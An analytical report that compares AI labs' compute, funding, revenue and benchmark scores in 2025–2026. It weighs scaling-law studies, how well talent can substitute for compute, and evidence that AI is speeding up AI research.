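Google is harder to track because Alphabet's spending covers much more than DeepMind. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI capital spending for the year, including Google's, at nearly $700 billion. Part of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Chip deliveries are a more direct sign. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. That is more computing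 power than DeepMind's entire estimated fleet in December 2025. Some of these chips are for Anthropic and other customers, but if DeepMind got even a third of them, it would have added over 600,000 H100e in a quarter. DeepMind could therefore have overtaken OpenAI by now, but no outsider could confirm it.

### Funding and revenue

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering (IPO) ever, raising $81 billion, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*. Pejic (2026) notes in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that a private sale of shares at the same time brought the total to $107 billion. Anthropic had already raised $65 billion in the spring, according to Your AI Reference (2026). Together, these sales raised $172 billion.

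OpenAI has struggled to add to the $122 billion it raised in early 2026. In the autumn it sought another $30 billion, then cut the target to $20 billion. Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that it had raised about $11 billion of this by early November, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. The round was still short of its target in December, leaving OpenAI's total for the two rounds at about $133 billion.

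Slow sales are one likely reason. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, the same as two months before and about 20% below its internal target. The report attributed this partly to the poor reception of OpenAI's newest model. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, while OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion.

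Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic books the customer's whole payment, whereas OpenAI used to book only its 20% share of Microsoft's equivalent sales. Early in 2026, OpenAI estimated that Anthropic's revenue would be about a quarter lower under OpenAI's method. The same reduction would put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $12.8 billion, still more than OpenAI's.

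Pejic is premature, at least on compute, in concluding that OpenAI has dropped out and that the race is now between Anthropic and Google. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026, but a person familiar with its finances told Fortune that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it would last almost three years at that rate. Huxiu's *谷歌开始夺回主导权* (2026), a commentary that favours Google, puts OpenAI's balance at about $100 billion and Anthropic's at more than $200 billion.

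Google's search advertising brought in about $230 billion in 2025, so the company doesn't have to persuade investors to fund each new model and can keep paying for DeepMind through a bad year more easily than either rival. But its money is limited, and Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits.

Spending commitments can be a misleading sign of which lab has the most compute. Anthropic's filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that only about half, $451.6 billion, falls before the end of 2030. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) puts OpenAI's commitments up to 2030 at $750 billion. OpenAI has therefore promised to buy more than Anthropic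 over the years that matter most for a race to human-level AI, and it has less revenue to pay for it.

### From money to working chips

A lab that raises money today has to sign a contract, wait for the chips and the building, and then wait for engineers to install and test the hardware. Epoch AI assumes installation alone takes six weeks to six months after the manufacturer records the sale. In early 2025, overheating in racks of Nvidia's new GB200 chips held up many installations for months.

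Google's stock of chips grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, so even a short delay in getting new chips running matters. With a delay of one quarter, the share running at the end of the year would be 1 / 3.7^0.25, or 72%, close to the 69% in Epoch AI's model. More than a million H100e that Google had already bought weren't yet running.

The wait for chips and buildings is usually longer. In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs, which it expected to start arriving in 2027. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it orders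 too little and can't pay if it orders too much. He said the company therefore plans for growth near the bottom tenth of what it thinks possible, which helps explain why it ran short of compute when demand rose sharply.

A lab can avoid the wait for new computing capacity by renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1, but this is expensive. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links these rentals to Anthropic's swing from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter to a $567 million operating loss in the third.

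Because of these delays, labs' compute in December 2026 comes mostly from deals they made in 2025 and early 2026. OpenAI has not lost any chips because of its weak autumn, and Anthropic will spend most of its IPO money on compute for 2027 and later. If human-level AI arrives within a year, labs' existing contracts will matter more than the cash they have just raised.

### The leader on each measure

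A forecaster who backs the lab with the most compute and money could mean OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Leader | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 | Google | About 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world's total |
| Compute used, December 2025 | Probably OpenAI | 1.74 million H100e, against 1.58 million for DeepMind |
| Compute for R&D, end of 2025 | OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Roughly 0.9 million and 1 million H100e, both very uncertain |
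| Compute spending in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic only | OpenAI | $50 billion planned, against $18.8 billion for Anthropic in nine months |
| Growth in compute spending, same two labs | Anthropic | Fourfold a year, against threefold |
| Large funding rounds in 2026 | Anthropic | $172 billion, against $133 billion for OpenAI |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026, same two labs | Anthropic | $17 billion, against about $10 billion |
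| Ability to pay without new investors | Google | About $230 billion from search advertising in 2025 |

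## Does the lab with more compute get the better model?

More compute is the main reason the best AI models improved so much between 2022 and 2025. But compute is a much weaker guide to which leading lab has the best model today, because the labs' compute differs by less than a factor of three, and differences in their methods can matter more than that. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI, yet by the following summer its best model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's.

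### Scaling laws

Researchers find a scaling law by training many models of different sizes and fitting a curve that predicts a model's error from the resources that went into training it. A well-known example from 2020, in the form that Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give, uses only training compute:

log(error) = a + b × log(training compute)

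Because b is negative, the error falls as compute rises. If b were −0.05, ten times the compute would cut the error by 11%, since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89. Using 1.5 times the compute would cut it by only 2%.

A law from 2022 separates the two things a lab can buy with training compute, a bigger model and more training text:

error = F + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the numbers that the model adjusts during training. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. F is the error that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the data. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. Meta trained Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 2 trillion tokens, which took around 6 × 70 billion × 2 trillion = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Enlarging a model without adding text shrinks only the term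 containing N, so two labs can use the same amount of compute and end up with different errors.

Both laws describe what happens when a lab changes the scale of training and keeps everything else the same. Rival labs use different data, designs and training techniques, and keep many of them secret. Comparing labs therefore requires separating the effect of compute from the effect of method.

### The MIT study

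Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to do this with 809 language models that came out between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + lab effect + model effect

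The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73%, and 2 for 88%. The period effect captures improvements that the whole field shared. The lab effect captures whatever makes one lab's models consistently better than other labs' models with the same compute, the "secret sauce" of the title. The model effect is everything left over.

Any of these effects can be expressed as an amount of compute:

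compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.79)

Microsoft's lab effect, for instance, was about 1.41, which means a small developer would have needed about 61 times as much compute as Microsoft to get the same score.

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, lab effects explained 14%, and differences between individual models explained 47%. Compute mattered much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues took the best model of the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the latest, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and divided each score among the terms of the equation. Compute accounted for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's, a range they summarise as 80–90%.

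From one model to the other, the score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, an increase of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute alone would have added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and lab methods 0.3. Model effects subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 used its compute less effectively than OpenAI's models usually do. The authors conclude that no company is likely to stay ahead for long without better access to compute than its rivals.

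The study also found large differences in compute efficiency. The 61-fold gap is between Microsoft, which specialised in small models, and small developers, so it isn't a gap between two contenders for human-level AI. The study's coefficients imply that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were 6 to 13 times as efficient as a small developer. The margins of error for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are so wide that we can't tell from the data which of the four was most efficient.

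Efficiency also varied widely within labs. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile from the same lab. On a mathematics benchmark, the difference was 186-fold. Some of these models were specialised for tasks the benchmark didn't cover, and some experiments worked out better than others.

The data are a limited guide to the labs in late 2026 because the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which do extra computation to work through a problem before answering. All the leading models are now reasoning models. When Mertens and colleagues included the ten reasoning models they had set aside, compute was still the largest influence on frontier progress, but its influence was smaller.

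The labs also don't publish the training compute of their biggest models, so the study uses outside estimates for 16 of them. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model known for its heavy use of compute. Without those 16 models, the frontier ends at DeepSeek-V3 instead of GPT-4.5, and compute grows about 80-fold instead of 5,000-fold. Compute then adds 1.5 to the log-odds and shared progress adds 0.7, so compute is still the largest contributor, but by a smaller margin.

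### Why a large effect over time can mean a small effect between rivals

Compute explained so much of the frontier's progress partly because it grew so much. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, it rose almost 5,000-fold, while shared methods improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5. Height similarly helps explain who becomes a professional basketball player, but it is much less useful for explaining which professional is best, because nearly all of them are tall. Compute probably also explains less about which of today's rivals has the best model, because they differ much less in how much they have. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic and 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

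Based on the study's slope of 0.79, a modest lead in compute raises a model's score only slightly. The base-10 logarithm of a 1.5-fold lead is 0.176, and 0.176 × 0.79 = 0.14 in log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to about 53%.

| Advantage | Gain in log-odds | Score, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the compute (OpenAI over Anthropic) | 0.14 | 53% |
| 2.8 times the compute (OpenAI over SpaceXAI) | 0.35 | 59% |
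| 41 times the efficiency (a lab's good models over its poor ones) | 1.27 | 78% |
| 5,000 times the compute (GPT-4.5 over Llama 2 70B) | 2.92 | 95% |

The first two rows assume that each lab puts the same share of its compute into training one model. Even if that is true, they may overstate the benefit of extra compute. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models from major developers, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.47. At that slope, a 1.5-fold compute advantage would lift a score of 50% to only 52%. Extra compute may do less for large models. But this group had only 61 models, and random errors in the compute estimates would also make the slope look flatter than it is.

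The 41-fold figure probably overstates how much differences in method matter between leading labs. It compares a lab's efficient models with its inefficient ones, whereas labs racing to human-level AI compete with their best models. Errors in the compute figures also make some models look more or less efficient than they were.

Two more recent comparisons suggest how many points a 1.5-fold lead in compute adds on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The first assumes that all recent progress came from compute. Epoch AI finds that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025. If each quadrupling added 14 points, a 1.5-fold lead would add 14 × ln(1.5) / ln(4), or about 4 points. This estimate is too high to the extent that better methods also raised the score.

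The second compares two models that OpenAI released in the same week of August 2025. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took about 13 times as much training compute as gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, and scored 9.4 points higher. At that rate, a 1.5-fold lead in compute would add about 1.5 points. OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it was giving away, so compute may account for less than the full 9.4 points.

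A lead of 1.5 to 4 points is small compared with the differences between labs' methods, but it could still decide a close race. In the summer of 2026, less than one point separated the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If the two labs' methods had been equally good, OpenAI's extra compute should have put it ahead.

### Ranking the labs by compute and by model

The table lists each lab's compute in December 2025 and its best ECI score then and seven months later, to show whether the labs' ranking by compute predicts their ranking by model quality. All scores come from the version of the index that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026.

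| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (million H100e) | Best ECI score, December 2025 | Best ECI score, end of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154.6 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 1.00 | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 154.3 (Muse Spark 1.1) |
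| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 153.9 (Grok 4.5) |

In December 2025, ranking the five labs by compute gave almost the same order as ranking them by model quality. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic held the top three places in the same order in both rankings, and only Meta and SpaceXAI swapped places. Of the 120 possible orders of five labs, only five match the compute order at least this closely, so a match this close would happen by chance about 4% of the time.

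The comparison with July 2026 is fairer because a lab needs months to turn chips into a finished model. In this comparison, Meta is fourth on both lists, and Anthropic is the exception, ranking third on compute but first on model quality. By the usual measure of agreement between rankings, 14 of the 120 possible orders (about 12%) would match at least this well.

Neither result is strong evidence, because there are only five labs and several are nearly tied. DeepMind could have ranked anywhere from first to fourth in compute. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which covers almost the whole interval for GPT-5.5 Pro. The bottom three labs were within a point of each other in July, and two weeks later Grok 4.6 overtook Meta's newest model.

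Good models bring in money that buys compute, so even a perfect match between the rankings of labs by compute and by model quality wouldn't show that compute produces good models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute as demand for its models grew rapidly. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI on compute in 2027, the two rankings may agree again, but Anthropic's better model will have come before its lead in compute.

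Moonshot, a Chinese lab not in the table, did better than its access to compute would suggest. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 157.3, higher than any model from Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that all Chinese companies together owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about a million H100e, roughly what Meta's lab used alone. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, so the true figure is higher.

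Comparing countries gives stronger evidence that more compute leads to better models. Every model to reach the top of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The difference in compute between the United States and China is many times larger than the difference between OpenAI and Anthropic, which may be why its effect is clearer.

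The order of the labs also depends on the test. On Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI was behind three labs with less compute in March 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives Anthropic 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that people should prefer its answer about 53% of the time, so the four were close to equal. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics when it came out, but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

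The most recent scores don't settle the order either. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 169 on the ECI, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon three points behind (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). On Artificial Analysis's index, which uses different tests, Opus 5.5 and Astra were also within a point of each other that month, but Gemini was much further back, at 50 against 58 for Opus (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174. These ECI scores can't be added to the table above, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results come in. Astra's score, for example, rose from 166 at launch to 169 in October.

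### Meta's Llama 4

Meta is one of the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute, but it has never had the top-scoring model on the ECI. Its worst result came in April 2025, when Llama 4 Maverick, the better of the two Llama 4 models it released, scored 133.0. OpenAI's o3, released ten days later, scored 147.1. At an improvement rate of 14 points a year, Meta was about a year behind. DeepSeek had matched Maverick's score the previous December with far fewer chips.

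Most of that gap came from reasoning, a method that o3 used and Meta had not yet adopted. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which came out in the same month and, like Llama 4 Maverick, was not a reasoning model, scored 137.5. That was about 4.5 points above Maverick and 9.5 points below o3. OpenAI had released its first reasoning models seven months earlier, and the smallest of them, o1-mini, already scored higher than Maverick.

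In the December 2025 comparison, Llama 4 makes compute look like a worse guide to model quality than it is. Meta trained the model before April 2025, so it could not have used most of the chips Meta had by December. Meta then reorganised its AI work and hired a new team, which released Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 152.6, almost 20 points above Llama 4 Maverick and 6 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, the best model at the time.

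Meta may have recovered because its compute let it catch up quickly once it had the right method, or because it hired new researchers. Either way, Meta missed an important idea despite its large supply of chips, and after a year of catching up it was still behind two labs whose resources are not clearly greater than its own.

### Grok 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2

A lab's total compute is only a rough guide to how much it used to train any one model, so comparing models' training compute is a more direct test. Epoch AI has estimated training compute for some of the leading models of 2025 and early 2026, and it labels how confident it is in each estimate.

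| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.6 (143.6–152.7) |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.4 (145.5–154.7) |

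Grok 4 used between seven and eight times as much training compute as GPT-5 and scored about 3 points lower. By the MIT study's slope, with that much extra compute Grok 4 should have scored about 67% on a test where GPT-5 scored 50%. DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4 with less than 1% of Grok 4's compute, and Kimi K2.5 scored higher than Grok 4 with slightly more than 1% of it.

The comparison with GPT-5 could be wrong. If Epoch AI's estimate is 2.8 times too high for Grok 4 and 2.8 times too low for GPT-5, the two models used the same compute, and errors of that size are quite possible in figures labelled speculative. The intervals for their ECI scores also overlap, so the models may have been about equally capable. Estimation errors are less likely to explain DeepSeek's efficiency, because the estimate for Grok 4 would have to be about 11 times too high and the one for DeepSeek-V3.2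 about 11 times too low for the two models to have used the same compute.

DeepSeek had almost five more months to benefit from progress across the field. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress made training 7.5 times more efficient over roughly 20 months. At that rate, five months would make training 7.5^(5/20), or about 1.7, times more efficient. The gap between Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 120-fold, so the later date explains little of it.

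Benchmark scores may also overstate how capable the Chinese models are. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* says that developers can tune a model to do well on particular tests, and that some evidence suggests developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. Results from Artificial Analysis also suggest this. In October 2026 it rebuilt its index so that 60% of it came from tests with private questions or answers, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the best model overall widened from 3 points to 12. It changed several of the tests at the same time, so tuning may explain only part of the increase.

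Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, could explain more. The stronger model's developer has already paid to discover how to solve the problems, and the new model only has to learn from the results. Estimates of the new model's training compute leave out the compute used to train the stronger one. If DeepSeek or Moonshot relied heavily on answers from American models, their low totals don't show how much compute they would have needed to reach the same level independently. We can't tell from the available estimates how much either lab did this.

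The reason for DeepSeek's efficiency matters a great deal in a race to be first. If the reason is better training methods, a lab that combined them with OpenAI's chips could move well ahead of everyone. If it is mainly distillation, DeepSeek can follow the leaders cheaply but will find it hard to pass them. Neither reason explains why Grok 4 didn't beat GPT-5 despite having far more training compute, by the best available estimate.

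## Can researchers, human or automated, make up for less compute?

Good researchers can probably make up for a modest shortage of compute, such as Anthropic's relative to OpenAI at the end of 2025, but not for a tenfold one. Automated researchers are less help to a lab with few chips, because they need chips to run on. They could also make the race much faster without changing the order of the labs.

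### People and chips as two inputs

A lab improves its methods by thinking of ideas and testing them, which takes both researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs in a standard formula from economics:

effort = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

K is the compute for experiments, L is the amount of research work, and γ is the weight given to compute, between 0 and 1. The important term is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a lab can replace one input with the other. Economists call this a constant-elasticity formula because σ is the same however much of each input a lab has. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

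If σ is above 1, compute and research work are substitutes. A lab with few chips can get by with more or better researchers, who might design experiments more carefully or learn from small ones. If σ is below 1, adding one input helps little without more of the other. The lab runs out of chips to test its researchers' ideas, and hiring more researchers soon adds almost nothing.

The table shows how much the result depends on σ when γ is one-half. Ten times the research work could mean ten times as many equally good people, or the same people working ten times as fast.

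| σ | Effort with 10 times the research work and the same compute | Research work needed to match a rival with 10 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times as much | 2.5 times the rival's |
| 1 | 3.2 times as much | 10 times the rival's |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times as much | No amount is enough |
| Close to 0 | No change | No amount is enough |

Effort then determines how fast the lab's algorithms improve:

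rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × effort^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ represents whether new ideas get easier or harder to find as the algorithms improve. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for people duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for example, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress.

### Two estimates that point in opposite directions

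Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between compute and staff from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the labs shifted heavily towards it, as you would expect if the two are easy to swap. The estimate was 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, labs used about 2.6% more compute per employee.

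But the labs' models also grew so much that an experiment close to the size of a frontier model became more expensive, even as each calculation became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more experiments.

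Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 data points, one for each lab in each year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every lab in every year, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, so the lower estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The higher estimate changed when they accounted for the size of the labs' AI models, which should not have happened if it came from the right model.

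Two analyses from November 2026 assume that σ is 1 instead of estimating it. One of them, Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research:

software progress = labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

By this formula, a lab whose rival has 1.5 times its research compute needs about 39% more research work than its rival to keep up. If the rival has ten times its compute, the lab needs 6.6 times as much. A lab could plausibly get the extra 39% by hiring better people or organising them better, but talent alone is unlikely to provide 6.6 times as much, because the richer rival can hire good people too.

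### What hiring can achieve

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines a tenfold gap in compute between labs. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined. Labs with less compute may develop more efficient methods out of necessity, and may take risks on unusual ideas that a lab with a far more expensive training run would avoid. DeepSeek, for example, developed well-known techniques for saving memory and for training models to reason. But Epoch AI expects labs with more compute to innovate at least as fast, because they can test more ideas and probably have the best researchers. For example, OpenAI and Google between them developed the transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models.

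Pay helps explain why researchers tend to join the labs with more compute. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Doubling the pay of 1,000 junior researchers would cost $350 million a year, less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. A lab that can afford a frontier data centre can therefore usually outbid a poorer lab for staff.

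Meta tried to catch up by hiring. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run its new lab. Sam Altman said Meta was also offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta was about a year behind the best model in April 2025, and the new team's Muse Spark models cut that to about seven months at the end of July 2026. Meta had plenty of chips throughout, so its recovery doesn't show what the same people could have done with fewer.

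Talent doesn't always go to the lab with the most compute. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment records, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it had hired at least two years earlier, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, even though Anthropic had less compute at the time. These figures predate Meta's recruiting drive and cover engineers in general, so they are weak evidence about where the best researchers want to work in late 2026.

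Researchers who change labs also take ideas with them, which tends to narrow the gap between rivals. Outsiders can sometimes work out a lab's method without hiring its researchers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, several labs built reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute.

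Epoch AI doubts that copying favours labs with little compute, because richer labs can copy them in return. It sees a stronger case for distillation, which might let a lab come close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute. For instance, the fully open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on one-sixth as much text, though distillation was only part of the method. Epoch AI still concludes that talent, copying and distillation together probably can't make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

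That is a serious problem for MiniMax, but much less of one for the leading American labs, whose compute differs by less than a factor of three. Among those labs, a talented team could make up for having fewer chips if σ isn't close to zero.

### How much AI already speeds up research

The best evidence on automated research comes from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

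The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other labs' models. METR also says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. The unreleased models make it hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, though Mowshowitz says someone who looked only at released models could argue this.

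METR's findings changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. METR's figures imply roughly the same speed-up, since 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale is 2^0.8, or 1.74. The November update put Anthropic five months ahead of the group's *AI 2027* scenario. Under even the group's most aggressive model in August, the chance of so large a speed-up by November was less than 4%.

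All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the labs deliberately slow down a lot. By their definition, a company would rather rely on such AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is a higher bar than human-level AI. Their simpler methods, which mostly extend recent trends, give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher. When they kept only the simulated futures from their full model that matched a 1.7-fold speed-up, the median was February 2027. METR's estimate was the largest single influence on the new forecasts, so much of the uncertainty in that estimate carries over to them.

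Tadepalli doubts that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas, a lab has good reason to spend more compute on testing them, and some of the acceleration then comes from the extra compute. In the formula he borrows, doubling the speed of software progress through labour alone takes 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, twice the labour is enough. After allowing for this, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

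Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, reaches a much larger figure for labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from a doubling of overall progress and works backwards:

1. Part of a model's improvement comes from training compute, which is not growing any faster than before. To double overall progress, better methods must therefore arrive about two to three times as fast.
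2. If labour and experiments are equally important and σ is 1, the speed-up in labour must be the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, keeping up the new pace takes more labour than reaching it did, so the speed-up today may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about twelvefold, from using its internal models. But self-reports can be too high. When employees earlier reported a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* warned that people may be using AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. The same doubling of progress can imply anything from two to ten times the labour, depending on how much extra compute the researchers had and how quickly ideas get harder to find.

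OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of its human researchers. The median researcher was using agents worth more than $600 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer, estimates from the company's chart that the median rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August, doubling about every six weeks on average. Most of the rise came after mid-July, when, he guesses, staff had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

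Higher spending doesn't prove that research is advancing equally fast. Humans still set OpenAI's research priorities, and high-level planning makes up a tiny share of what the agents produce. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to step in at least once. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and limit the overall pace. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the whole job would go only ten times as fast.

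METR's estimate and OpenAI's figures measure such different things that they can't show which lab is gaining more from automation.

### Automated researchers run on chips

Whitfill and Wu write a lab's research work as the sum of what people and AI do:

L = H + (A × K_inf) / c

H is human labour, K_inf is the compute for running AI researchers, and c is the compute each one needs. Better algorithms (a higher A) let the lab run more AI researchers on the same chips. If a lab has 1,000 human researchers and runs 50,000 equally good AI researchers, the humans supply about 2% of the labour, and the rest depends on the lab's chips and algorithms.

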